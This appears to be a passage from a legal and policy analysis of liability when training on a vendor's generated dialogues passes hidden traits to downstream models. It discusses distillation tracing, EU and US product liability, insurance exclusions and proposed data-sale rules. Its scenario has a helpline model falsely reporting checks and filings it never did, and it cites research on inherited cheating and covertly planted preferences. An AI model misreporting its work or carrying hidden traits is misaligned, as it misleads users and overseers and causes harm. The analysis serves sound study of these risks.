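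Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can know the false-positive rate of a test for whether a large commercial model was trained on a given text, because measuring it would require training the same model again without that text. They accept three methods as sound: detecting a watermark, showing that the model reproduces a long passage, and inserting randomly chosen text into the data before anyone trains on it.

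V could use random insertion to trace leaks by putting a different random nine-digit order number into the dialogues it sends each buyer. Suppose developer D's model assigns a higher probability to the number from B's copy than to any of 999 other random numbers. If D had never trained on that copy, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,000, so V would have good evidence that D used the file and that B's copy was the one that leaked. A poor rank would prove little, because D's model may not have memorised the number.

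A version of the shared-data problem also affects watermarks. As marked text spreads across the web, B could pick up Claude's mark by collecting ordinary pages. Marked pages would probably make up far less than 5% of B's training data, but this innocent explanation will matter more as tests become more sensitive.

When a model has several teachers, it may be unclear which one a test should identify. If V used Qwen to reword dialogues from A's model, the style might point to either one, and Rawat and colleagues do not resolve this case. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) describes a finer method that compares how probable each sentence of a distilled model's answer is under the teacher and under the original student. It could show that some habits were the student's own, but it needs access to both models.

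In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) had an AI agent read the public documents behind four model releases and follow every reference to another model or dataset. The agent found 1,060 dependencies, some of them eight steps back, and in several cases the developers had not known about them. Many uses of a model, such as filtering data or judging answers, leave little or no trace in the new model's weights, so these documents may be the only evidence.

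A watermark can also pass through a chain of models. In *GenoTrace* (2026), a study of DNA models, a teacher that had learned from marked text passed the mark on, and the test detected it 95.3% of the time. The experiments did not establish that a mark passes between models that split sequences into tokens differently. Such transfer seems more likely between language models, since Chang and colleagues detected the mark of a Qwen-based teacher in Llama students. Finding A's mark in a model therefore does not show that the model's developer dealt with A, or even with V.

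When Rawat and colleagues tested well-known models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B looked most like a student of DeepSeek-R1. R1 in turn showed signs of OpenAI's o1 and of an earlier QwQ. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the top candidate teachers were R1 and the earlier QwQ. It is more likely that all these models carry traces of o1 than that OpenAI copied Chinese developers. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, so o1 ranks low as a candidate. Rawat and colleagues call the GPT-OSS result highly uncertain, partly because the earlier version they used for comparison was the very old GPT-2 XL.

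### Models that give the wrong name

A model's claim to be ChatGPT is poor evidence that its developer copied ChatGPT. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models claimed to come from another developer, most often OpenAI. Copying is one possible cause, but chatbot transcripts are common on the public web, so a model can also learn "I am ChatGPT" from pages its developer never examined. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) raises the possibility that the model made the name up.

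A model's answer about its identity also depends on how someone asks. *STEMMA* (2026) describes a system that asked models adversarial questions about their identity. It succeeded up to 82% of the time against some models and never against others. A wrong name is a reason to run a better test, but the right name doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on a teacher's outputs. A system prompt can give a model any name, and a developer can remove the teacher's name from a dataset with a simple search.

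### What a result could prove

Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies a customer, so even a perfect match would show only that Claude was probably involved in writing the text. A would still need its own logs or V's invoices to win a claim against V. To hold B liable for inducing V's breach, A must also prove that B knew about the ban, which no test of a model can show.

A test could still be important if B denies using the dialogues at all. A watermark result with a well-measured error rate is strong evidence that B's model learned from A's text, directly or through another model. American civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not. The list of 39 flagged models would fall just short of that standard by itself, but would easily exceed it when combined with the invoices. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges also consider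 a method's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. This favors the watermark tests, because their error rates come from a key chosen at random.

That advantage disappears if A can choose the key after seeing B's model, since A could try thousands until one happened to match. A should therefore publish a hash of its key when it starts marking text, and an independent expert should run the test. B's experts should be able to repeat it on models that both sides agree were not trained on A's text.

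B cannot clear itself with a negative result and would do better to produce its training records. Jang and colleagues stress that when their method identifies no candidate, it means only that the present evidence supports none of them. Chang and colleagues likewise say that a low score does not show a model is clean.

In a dispute between B and V, the best evidence is the file of dialogues itself. If V promised that A's model wrote every dialogue, and A watermarks its model's text, A can check the dialogues for the watermark. If A finds none in so much text, that would strongly suggest that another model wrote it, provided the version of A's model that V named was already using the watermark. Otherwise B can fall back on a classifier and V's request logs.

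Regulators can accept weaker test results because they can demand documents before they punish anyone. The EU's AI Office could run a text-only test on models whose public summaries name no teacher model, and ask the providers of flagged models for their technical files. A provider flagged by mistake would have to do some paperwork. If the AI Office imposed fines based on the test alone, about half could penalize the wrong companies.

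## Liability to people harmed by an inherited trait

Suppose C turns B's model into a public helpline for household appliances. A customer asks whether a spare valve fits her pressure cooker. The helpline answers that it has checked the manufacturer's parts list and the valve fits, but it never opened the list. The valve doesn't fit, and steam burns her and damages her kitchen. A café owner asks the same helpline to file a warranty claim for his espresso machine. It falsely reports that it has filed the claim. The deadline passes, and he pays €4,000 for the repair.

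Investigators later find that the model tends to report work it has not done, and that this tendency came from A's model through V's dialogues. The burned customer has a good claim against C and a harder one against B. V and A may owe her nothing, although the fault began with them.

### Who was careless

Negligence is carelessness that harms someone to whom the careless person owed a duty. The victim doesn't need a contract with the defendant. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held Buick liable to a driver hurt when a wooden wheel collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer and another company had made the wheel. Buick could have found the bad wood by inspecting the wheel. By the same reasoning, B can't simply rely on V's promises, nor can C on B's model card. The court left open whether the wheel's maker would also have been liable, but later courts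 accepted that makers of components can be.

A defendant must have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, but need not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. Before Cloud and colleagues published their results in July 2025, hardly any developer could have known that filtered text might pass on a hidden trait. A developer that buys generated data today has less excuse, especially since Dubiński and colleagues transferred a habit of cheating. B could answer that Nief and colleagues called the effect unstable, but a risk can be foreseeable while researchers still disagree about its size. The law firm CMS warns in *The Data Drought* (2026) that companies using AI tools trained on synthetic data are more exposed to liability. The note concerns compounding errors, not hidden traits, and cites no case, so it adds little to what B should have known.

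The burned customer can argue more simply that C should have tested its model for false reports of completed work, whatever their cause, because these have long been a known problem with language models.

American courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm it would prevent, following *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). C could easily have tested the helpline by giving it 100 tasks and comparing each claim to have checked something with the log of files the model opened. If the habit appears in 7% of tasks, the chance that none of the 100 shows it is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or less than 0.1%. B could have run the same test, but might have missed a habit that appears only under C's system prompt. C can't defend itself by showing that other helplines skip such tests. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing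 without working radios, though few tugs carried them.

V could have trained comparison copies, so a court might find V careless if it tested nothing. A is harder to fault. It may have foreseen that someone would train on its model's answers, because developers publish reports about people doing so, but it is difficult to say what A should have done to protect the users of a stranger's model. A court could more easily find that A owed those users a duty if A had followed the American agencies' advice and secretly altered its answers to a suspected distiller, because A would then have worsened text that it expected someone to train on.

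### Tracing the harm back to A

The customer must also prove causation. Against C, she needs to show only that the false answer led to the burn. Against B, V or A, she must also link their conduct to that particular answer, which is harder because even a model without the inherited habit sometimes reports work it hasn't done.

Let r₀ be the rate of false reports without V's dialogues and r₁ the rate with them. If the dialogues only add false reports, the share of those reports due to the dialogues is

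$$\text{share} = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1}$$

If the rate rises from 2% to 7%, V's file caused 71% of the false reports, so it more likely than not caused the one she received. If the rate rises from 3% to 5%, the file caused only 40% of them, and no victim could prove by statistics alone that the file caused hers. American courts have applied this reasoning in drug cases. When *Daubert* returned to the federal appeals court in 1995, the judges required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

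Some effects in the published experiments are large enough to pass. In the chess experiment, cheating rose from 10.9% to 58.3% of games, so the increase makes up 81% of the final rate. But that student learned from the teacher's probabilities, which V does not sell. To measure the two rates here, an expert would have to retrain B's model without V's dialogues. Ancestry tests can help show that the dialogues came from A's model, but they don't measure how much the dialogues changed the helpline.

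The defendants will also argue that someone else's later conduct broke the chain of causation. V violated A's terms, B chose the training settings, and C released the helpline without testing it. A foreseeable later act does not usually break the chain. V sold the file for training, so it can hardly call B's training unforeseeable. A has a better argument, because V hid its conduct from A.

If several suppliers might have caused the harm, the customer could invoke *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters had carelessly fired towards the same man, and the California Supreme Court required each to prove that his shot was not the one that hit him. The rule would help a customer suing two careless vendors, but it would help much less if B had mixed V's dialogues with nine other sources whose makers had been careful.

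### Losses that are only financial

The café owner has no injury or property damage, and American courts generally don't let someone recover a purely financial loss from a stranger in negligence. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court denied compensation to businesses that had lost income when a nearby gas leak drove residents away. The court worried that liability for such losses would have no clear limit, and the same concern applies to a model with thousands of downloads. German negligence law similarly protects listed interests, such as health and property, but not wealth as such.

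The café owner has a better claim against C, which dealt with him directly. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a traveller about C$812 after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found negligent misrepresentation. It did not need to ask who had trained the chatbot, and a court hearing the claim against C wouldn't either.

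In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made such cases easier. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The directive would have applied to any loss that national law already compensates. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. Claims for purely financial loss therefore still depend on the national laws of the 27 member states.

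### The EU's new product liability rules

The burned customer is much better off. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853, adopted in 2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It expressly counts software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it online, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

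Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and only for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless its owner uses it exclusively for work; and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. This covers her burns and the damage to her kitchen, but not the café owner's €4,000, because pure economic loss does not trigger liability. Neither does discrimination, so a rejected job applicant could not use the Directive against a recruitment model that had inherited a bias.

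| Firm | Likely role under the Directive | Its best argument |
|---|---|---|
| C | Manufacturer of the helpline | The false answer was only information |
| B | Manufacturer of a component, the model | The model is free open-source software supplied non-commercially |
| V | Perhaps manufacturer of a component, the dialogues | Text is information |
| A | Manufacturer of a separate product | Its model is not part of the helpline |

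C's argument comes from *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian case about a newspaper health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's highest court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. C will probably lose the argument that the helpline also only gave bad advice, because the helpline was supposed to open a parts list and didn't, which looks more like software failing to do its job. The new Directive also names AI systems as products that can cause damage when they run. C would have a better chance if the model had read the list and misunderstood it.

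B will try to rely on the exemption for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting a model on an open repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market. But supplying it free doesn't guarantee the exemption, because a company can give software away as part of its business. If B published the weights to attract customers to a paid service, a court could well find commercial activity. The Directive describes open-source licences as ones that let anyone run, change and redistribute the software, which fits Apache 2.0 better than Llama's terms.

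If B asks downloaders for contact details so that it can warn them of a fault, its supply could count as commercial. The Directive treats supply in exchange for personal data as commercial unless the supplier uses the data exclusively to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. B should therefore keep these details away from its sales staff. Even if B is exempt, C remains liable for the model it built into its product.

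### Whether a dataset is a component

The maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the finished product defective. V will argue that dialogues are text, and that the Directive excludes information. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that guide courts, state that product liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books, or to "the mere source code of software". They also state that digital files as such are not products, and expressly include only digital manufacturing files, such as a design for a 3D printer.

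V can also deny that anyone integrated its dialogues into anything. B's software used them to adjust the model's weights, and B could then delete the file without changing the model. V can compare the dialogues to a textbook, which shapes an engineer's work but is not a component of her bridge.

The customer can reply that a component is defined more broadly than a product. It is "any item, whether tangible or intangible", including a raw material or a related digital service, that someone integrates into a product. Another recital refers to cases where a component "itself is a product", which implies that some components are not. Information might therefore be a component even if it is excluded from the definition of a product. The recitals give the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a related service that counts as a component.

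The Directive's purpose also favours her, because it aims to hold liable any manufacturer involved in production whose contribution is defective, and V made the dialogues for training, not for reading. She could reply to the engineer comparison that an engineer uses judgement when applying a textbook, whereas training software adjusts the weights to reproduce whatever the file contains.

V has the stronger argument on the present text, but only slightly. The traffic-data example concerns a service that keeps running while the product is in use, and a file that B can delete after training does not fit "integrated into" well. A national court would have good reason to refer the question to the EU's highest court.

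V's liability could depend on whether it sells B the dialogues or a LoRA adapter that V has trained on them. The adapter would almost certainly be a component, because B's software would run it. V could therefore be liable only for the adapter, even if both would pass on the same trait.

A claim against A is more remote because nobody built A's model into the helpline. The customer would have to argue that the model was a defective product and caused her burns through a chain of other firms. Defectiveness depends on the safety the public can expect in reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, so A's ban on training would not automatically protect it. But a court would first have to accept that the safety of A's assistant includes the safety of models trained on its answers.

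### Evidence and defences

Under the Directive, the customer must prove her damage, the defect and the link between them, but once she makes her claim plausible, a court can order C to disclose relevant evidence, such as the log showing that the model never opened the parts list. If C refuses, the court presumes that the helpline was defective. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, and this failure might count as one.

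If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes the defect or link unless C rebuts the presumption. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty. Under them, she doesn't have to explain how an AI system works inside, so she can win against C without knowing about subliminal learning.

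These rules help her less against V. The disclosure duty applies to defendants and leaves disclosure by anyone outside the lawsuit to national law, so suing C does not by itself give her V's prompts. The presumption covers the link between a product's defect and the damage, but it does not mention the link she would have to prove, between a defective component and the defect in the finished product.

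C may plead that nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not on what C knew, at any time while the product was under C's control. Because C can update the helpline every day, C has to keep up with research published after the launch. The defence also depends on whether anyone could have found this particular defect, and 100 test tasks would have been enough to find it. The defence would be stronger for a hidden trait that appears only after a rare cue.

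B could argue that the habit did not exist when it released the weights and arose only from C's fine-tuning. If V made a component, it could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from B's design or instructions. That defense might succeed if the trait transferred only because of the LoRA rank B chose. None of the firms can limit its liability to the customer by contract, so V's $200,000 cap does not limit her claim.

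Each liable party owes her the whole amount and can then seek a share from the others. She must sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and the responsible firm, and within ten years of the product coming onto the market, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. B's contract claim against V may expire after two to four years. If she sues in year six, B could have to pay her after its contract claim has expired. B could still rely on the Directive's right of recourse, but only if V's dialogues are a component, so the component question matters most to B here.

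### When the rules start

According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, following a correction that moved the start by a day. If B released its weights last summer and C launches the helpline in January, the new directive applies to C's helpline, but B's model falls under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. A substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules.

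Each member state must write the Directive into its law by 9 December. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven at an early stage. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. An EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a customer in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on existing national law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

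National laws will also differ. Finland is keeping its rule that manufacturers are liable even for defects nobody could have discovered, while Germany exempts manufacturers from liability for such defects except in genetic engineering. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for complex cases, but the law firm Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive permits that.

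### Agreements with suppliers of high-risk systems

The AI Act could give C the information it needs to prevent such harm, but only if C's system is high-risk. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A system that screens job applicants is high-risk, but an appliance helpline normally is not.

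If C built a recruitment system on B's model, C would need an agreement with B. The Act exempts suppliers of free open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models, so B might have to sign one even though C only downloaded a file. C has no such agreement with V, because V supplied B. Whether B would need an agreement with V depends on whether B is itself the provider of a high-risk system. The Act's recitals mention model training among the things third parties contribute, which suggests that the requirement could cover a data vendor. However, the article does not expressly require B to pass V's answers on to C.

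This duty appears to be among those the July amendment postponed. Once it applies, a missing agreement would not by itself entitle a victim to compensation. But the Act also requires providers to examine where the training data for high-risk systems came from and to check it for biases. If C ignored a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, a court applying the product liability Directive would presume that C's system was defective.

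### American courts and the meaning of "product"

Most American states also hold sellers strictly liable for defective products, even if they weren't careless, but courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a scoring system that helped judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, because it was neither tangible nor sold commercially and it provided information and guidance. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), another federal appeals court held that a mushroom encyclopedia was not a product, even though readers who relied on it had needed liver transplants. That court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and compared the charts to a compass.

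In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's death. The court let her product liability claim proceed (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*), but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas it expressed. According to a George Mason University presentation (2026), the ruling means that an AI app may be a product and not merely a service or expression. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as a component maker, because the mother alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its model into the app.

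The ruling decided only what the mother could try to prove, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) noted in December 2025 that no court had decided a chatbot maker's liability. Still, *Garcia* helps the burned customer against C. It helps less against A, which sold access to V and took no part in building B's model. V could argue that its dialogues are like the encyclopedia, and the customer could argue that they are like the charts because B's software used the dialogues as a tool.

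People have sued suppliers of training data for other reasons. In *Vance v. IBM* (2020), people whose photographs were in IBM's face dataset sued under an Illinois privacy law, and a federal judge let much of the case proceed. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, which publishes image datasets, for copying one of his pictures, and lost in a Hamburg court in 2024. Both suits were about what had gone into the data, and neither decides what a supplier owes to someone harmed by a model trained on that data.

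### Bills that would change American law

No proposal in the U.S. Congress explicitly addresses inherited traits. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), introduced by Senators Durbin and Hawley, comes closest. It treats AI systems as products and defines a system's design to include the selection of training data and any unexpected behaviours. It also counts financial injury as harm, so the café owner could sue. B chose V's dialogues and C fine-tuned the result, so each could be liable as a developer. V probably could not be, because it designed a dataset rather than an AI system.

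The bill would also let a victim pursue the company that runs a system if the system's developer is insolvent or out of reach. If both companies contributed to the harm, each would be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". That wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally makes each defendant liable for the whole loss.

The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, on 19 November. The announcement (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) mentioned civil penalties but not compensation for victims. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft goes further and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. An inherited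 habit of false reporting is clearly unintended, but the bill focuses on frontier models, the most advanced ones. B's small model may not qualify, and A could say that the model that acted was not its own.

Other drafts overlap with these. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes House Democrat Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders harmed by an AI system to sue its developer. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a Senate bill on hacking by AI agents, which would not help either of C's customers. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill would instead protect developers from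 some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained their models (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, 2025). That disclosure might make the teacher's name public, but victims would lose some of their ability to sue.

V could be liable if a state adopted the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risks. The bill defines a distributor to include anyone who supplies a frontier model's outputs to others in the course of business. If A's assistant is a frontier model, V would be a distributor. V would share liability with A if a court found that A's model was defective and that each firm's conduct was a proximate cause of the burn. The bill excludes people whose contribution was too remote, so V and A would both argue about remoteness. It would also void any promise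 to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the act, including the promise V made to A by accepting terms like Anthropic's.

### Which rule makes the firms more careful

Suppose V could spend $30,000 on tests that cut the chance of a harmful trait from 2% to 0.5%, and that such a trait would do $4 million of harm to the public. The tests would prevent an expected $60,000 of harm, so V ought to run them.

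Under a negligence rule, V weighs the $30,000 cost of testing against the payments to victims it expects to avoid. If victims could trace the trait to V and prove carelessness in only one case in five, testing would save V $12,000, so V would skip the tests. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. But if V has only $200,000 to lose, testing saves it at most 1.5% of that, or $3,000. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and stricter liability for V alone doesn't solve it.

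B has more to lose. If B could pay the full $4 million and victims could reliably recover it, B would gain $60,000 from tests that cost $30,000. B would then have good reason to pay V to run the tests, or to buy from someone else. Strict liability for B and C therefore puts pressure on V through the contract, provided B and C can check what V did. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues separately that strict liability would lead frontier developers to make models safe before release. That argument fits a developer's own products but is less convincing for A's liability to strangers, because A cannot test models it doesn't know about.

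The rules for sharing liability mostly determine who bears the loss when one firm can't pay. Suppose the customer's damages are €100,000 and a court assigns 60% of the responsibility to V, 30% to B and 10% to C. If V is bankrupt and each firm owes only its own share, she gets €40,000. If the firms are jointly and severally liable, she can collect the full €100,000 from B or C. Joint and several liability gives B and C a reason to choose solvent suppliers, but C could have to pay far more than its share for a fault it had little chance of tracing. It might also discourage B from publishing open weights, which would hurt developers who use them safely.

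### What insurers exclude

Insurance could solve part of V's problem by providing money to meet its promises, but cover for AI is uncertain. A company's general liability policy normally pays for bodily injury and property damage, so it might cover the burned customer's claim. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions written by Verisk, which drafts policy wording for the industry. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury and damage arising out of generative AI. If C's policy included it, C would have to pay for the burns itself.

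The café owner's loss would fall under a different policy, for professional errors. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for such policies that applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. These exclusions are optional, so two companies with the same kind of policy can have very different cover. Liability policies often also exclude obligations a company accepts by contract beyond what the law would impose. V's insurer might therefore pay a victim but refuse to pay for retraining B's model.

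Some insurers now sell policies for AI failures. They have little claims history to base prices on, and a trait in one popular dataset could produce claims from every buyer in the same month. A policy that pays only when a model's performance falls below its starting level would not help C, because the model had the trait from the first day.

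## Proposed rules for the trade in generated data

The two academic proposals closest to this trade predate the owl experiments, which Cloud and colleagues published in July 2025, so neither could account for traits carried by text that looks clean. Later proposals mostly concern documentation or liability for AI in general. Some of the more useful rules for a vendor like V appear in no published proposal and are only inferences from the experiments.

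V's dialogues had two hidden faults with different sources, so a rule can catch one and miss the other. The habit of reporting work that hadn't been done came from A's model. The preference for one courier company came from a system prompt that V wrote and kept out of its schedule.

| Rule | Habit from A's model | Preference from V's prompt | How an outsider could check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
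| Vendors identify their customers | No effect | No effect | Compare the customer list with invoices |
| Vendors name the teacher | Helps to trace it | Misleads, unless V also discloses the prompt | A's receipts or logs |
| Vendors test a trained student | Can find it by comparison with a second teacher | Can find it by comparison with a copy made without the prompt | Repeat the test |
| Extra tests for a shared base model | Helps if A's model and B's share a base | Same | Compare the weights |
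| Vendors warn earlier buyers | Limits the harm after discovery | Same | Ask for the messages |
| Protection for vendors that disclose and test | Works only through the tests | Works through the tests and the disclosed prompt | Audit the tests |
| Later developers document the teacher | Gives C the name of A's model | Works only if the prompt's record goes too | Ancestry tests, within limits |
| Contract alone | Depends on the tests B demands | Depends on whether B demands the prompt | Usually impossible |

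### Customer identification and outside evaluators

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes that data vendors identify their customers, as banks do. Vendors and developers would also disclose datasets to a third-party or government evaluator. The rules would take effect in phases, with thresholds to spare small firms.

Customer identification is aimed at dangerous buyers, and B is an honest company that wants a customer-service model. The rule would not expose or prevent either fault. It would give V a reliable list of buyers, which V needs if it ever has to warn them.

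Disclosure to an evaluator is more promising. An evaluator who read only the dialogues would probably miss both faults, but one who also had V's prompts would see the courier instruction at once, without training a model. V could accept this because the evaluator would keep the prompts confidential. The thresholds are a weakness, since V is a small firm and might be exempt. Exempting small datasets instead of small firms would be no safer. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 datasets of only about 150 examples each that change a model's behaviour outside the subject of the data.

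Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a developer can generate data covertly in-house, with no vendor to identify anyone. Thakur and Hausenloy (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data*, add that governing a supply chain stops making sense when the same people generate, process and train on the data. This problem matters less for V's sale, where the firms are separate. A developer that generates its own data also at least knows the teacher and the prompt. But the rule would, oddly for a safety measure, burden companies that buy data and spare those large enough to make their own.

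Thakur and Hausenloy suggest three technical uses for synthetic data but no rule for selling it. Developers could generate attacks to train against, fill gaps in unbalanced datasets, and write text that reinforces chosen values. The last idea looks riskier now than it did in March 2025, because text written to teach good values can also carry hidden traits of the model that generated it.

How much a rule restricting access to generated data would hinder open research depends on how widely it applies. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that distillation data can make a student model more accepting of harm even when the data contains no harmful requests or refusals. The researchers plan to release that data only to people who request access for research. This restriction is sensible for data made with a dangerous teacher model, but requiring it for every dataset on Hugging Face would end anonymous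 downloads of harmless ones.

### Naming the teacher on every sale

*The Urgency of Standards for Synthetic Data* (Momha, 2026) proposes a documentation standard that would record who generated a dataset, which models they used, what assumptions are built into the generator, and the known limitations, test results and version numbers. Voluntary schemes ask for less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) asks developers for their five largest sources of synthetic data and the main purpose of each. V's 50,000 dialogues would rarely be among a large developer's top five.

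Naming A's model would have helped investigators trace the false-reporting habit in B's model, though it would not have prevented it. For the courier preference, investigators who had only the model's name would have looked at the wrong company. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that both the generating model and the prompts affect which traits a student acquires. A rule for sales should therefore require disclosure of both, with the prompt going only to buyers bound to keep it secret. Momha's standard does not expressly include prompts, so adding them is an inference from the experiments.

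The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has made the best-known case against this kind of duty, although it was opposing a copyright bill, California's A.B. 412, which would require developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Writing for the EFF in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, Mullin (2026) argues that compliance is practically impossible because the information often does not exist. In an earlier article, *California’s A.B. 412* (2025), he warned that the bill could crush startups and leave the field to the largest companies.

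The comparison is limited because A.B. 412 concerns works by huge numbers of strangers, whereas V already has a record of the model's name and the prompt. Sellers of old datasets without such records should be able to write "unknown", and buyers can then pay less or run more tests.

Open research could easily bear this burden. *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (2026) recommends that researchers publish their synthetic data with the generator's architecture, settings, random seeds and a summary of its training data. None of the studies it reviewed had fully released its synthetic data. The paper attributes this to research culture rather than technology, since ordinary public repositories have ample room for the files.

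### Testing a student before the sale

Requiring sellers to train a student model on the data before selling it is also an inference, though researchers have called for parts of it. Cloud and colleagues want safety evaluations that go deeper than a model's behaviour. Dong, Liu and colleagues want evaluations at the scale at which developers will use the data (*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, 2026).

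Reading the file would be cheaper. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 datasets. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time, so having one read the file is a worthwhile first check. But the 50% baseline means that both were in effect choosing between two answers, and B would have no answers to choose from. On the other hand, Ye and colleagues selected their datasets partly for being hard to predict, so ordinary files may be easier.

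Statistical screening has similar limits. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports partial success in detecting deliberately biased datasets, but a tester has to know which bias to look for. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that the direction in which subliminal data would push a model's weights correlates with the steering vector applied to the teacher. This is promising for audits, but B does not know which vector to compare that direction with.

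Training a student model avoids some of these problems, and a vendor would naturally offer a sample for this. Dong and colleagues show why a sample can mislead. They gave a teacher model a malicious system prompt, had it generate unrelated text, and filtered the output. They then trained student models on different amounts of this text and asked each one 300 safety questions.

| Training data | Unsafe answers, model judges | Unsafe answers, human judges |
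|---|---|---|
| Teacher without the malicious prompt | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 examples | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 examples | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 examples | 33.7% | 38.0% |

A small sample can also point to the wrong trait. If a teacher model preferred tigers, its student might prefer lions at first. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference for the intended animal increased more than its preference for any alternative for only 2 of the 16 animals tested. With 40,000 examples, it did so for 14. Dong and colleagues also confirmed that repeating a small set of examples does not make up for having less data.

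Suppose training on V's full file raises a student's rate of false reports from 2% to 7%, but training on a sample of one fifth of the file raises it only to 3%. In 300 test tasks, the control would make about six false reports and the student trained on the sample about nine, a difference that chance could easily explain. The student trained on the full file would make about 21.

The test should cover the whole file, and the computing cost is no obstacle for a dataset of this size. One modern AI chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could train Qwen2.5-7B on three passes through V's dialogues in under two and a half hours. Designing the tests and checking the answers would cost far more than the training. V's main worry is that B might keep the file without paying, so an independent tester could hold the file, train B's base model on it and give B only the results.

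Fully testing a dataset of several hundred billion tokens could cost nearly as much as the buyer's own training run, so the buyer would have to accept tests on a large sample and repeat them on its finished model. Free research datasets should be exempt from compulsory testing, or many students and hobbyists would stop publishing them.

### Extra care for a shared base model

Traits pass far more readily between models that share a base model. From this, one could infer a rule that requires the full test for a sale whenever the model that generated the data has the same base as the buyer's model.

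Recent results make this less attractive as the only trigger. Ye and colleagues optimised their datasets against a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, but many of the datasets also changed models of other families and sizes. Dong and colleagues still found some transfer between families after subtracting the effects of ordinary text from the same teachers. Many of Ye and colleagues' datasets probably work through what the examples say, which any model can learn from, so different starting weights offer less protection.

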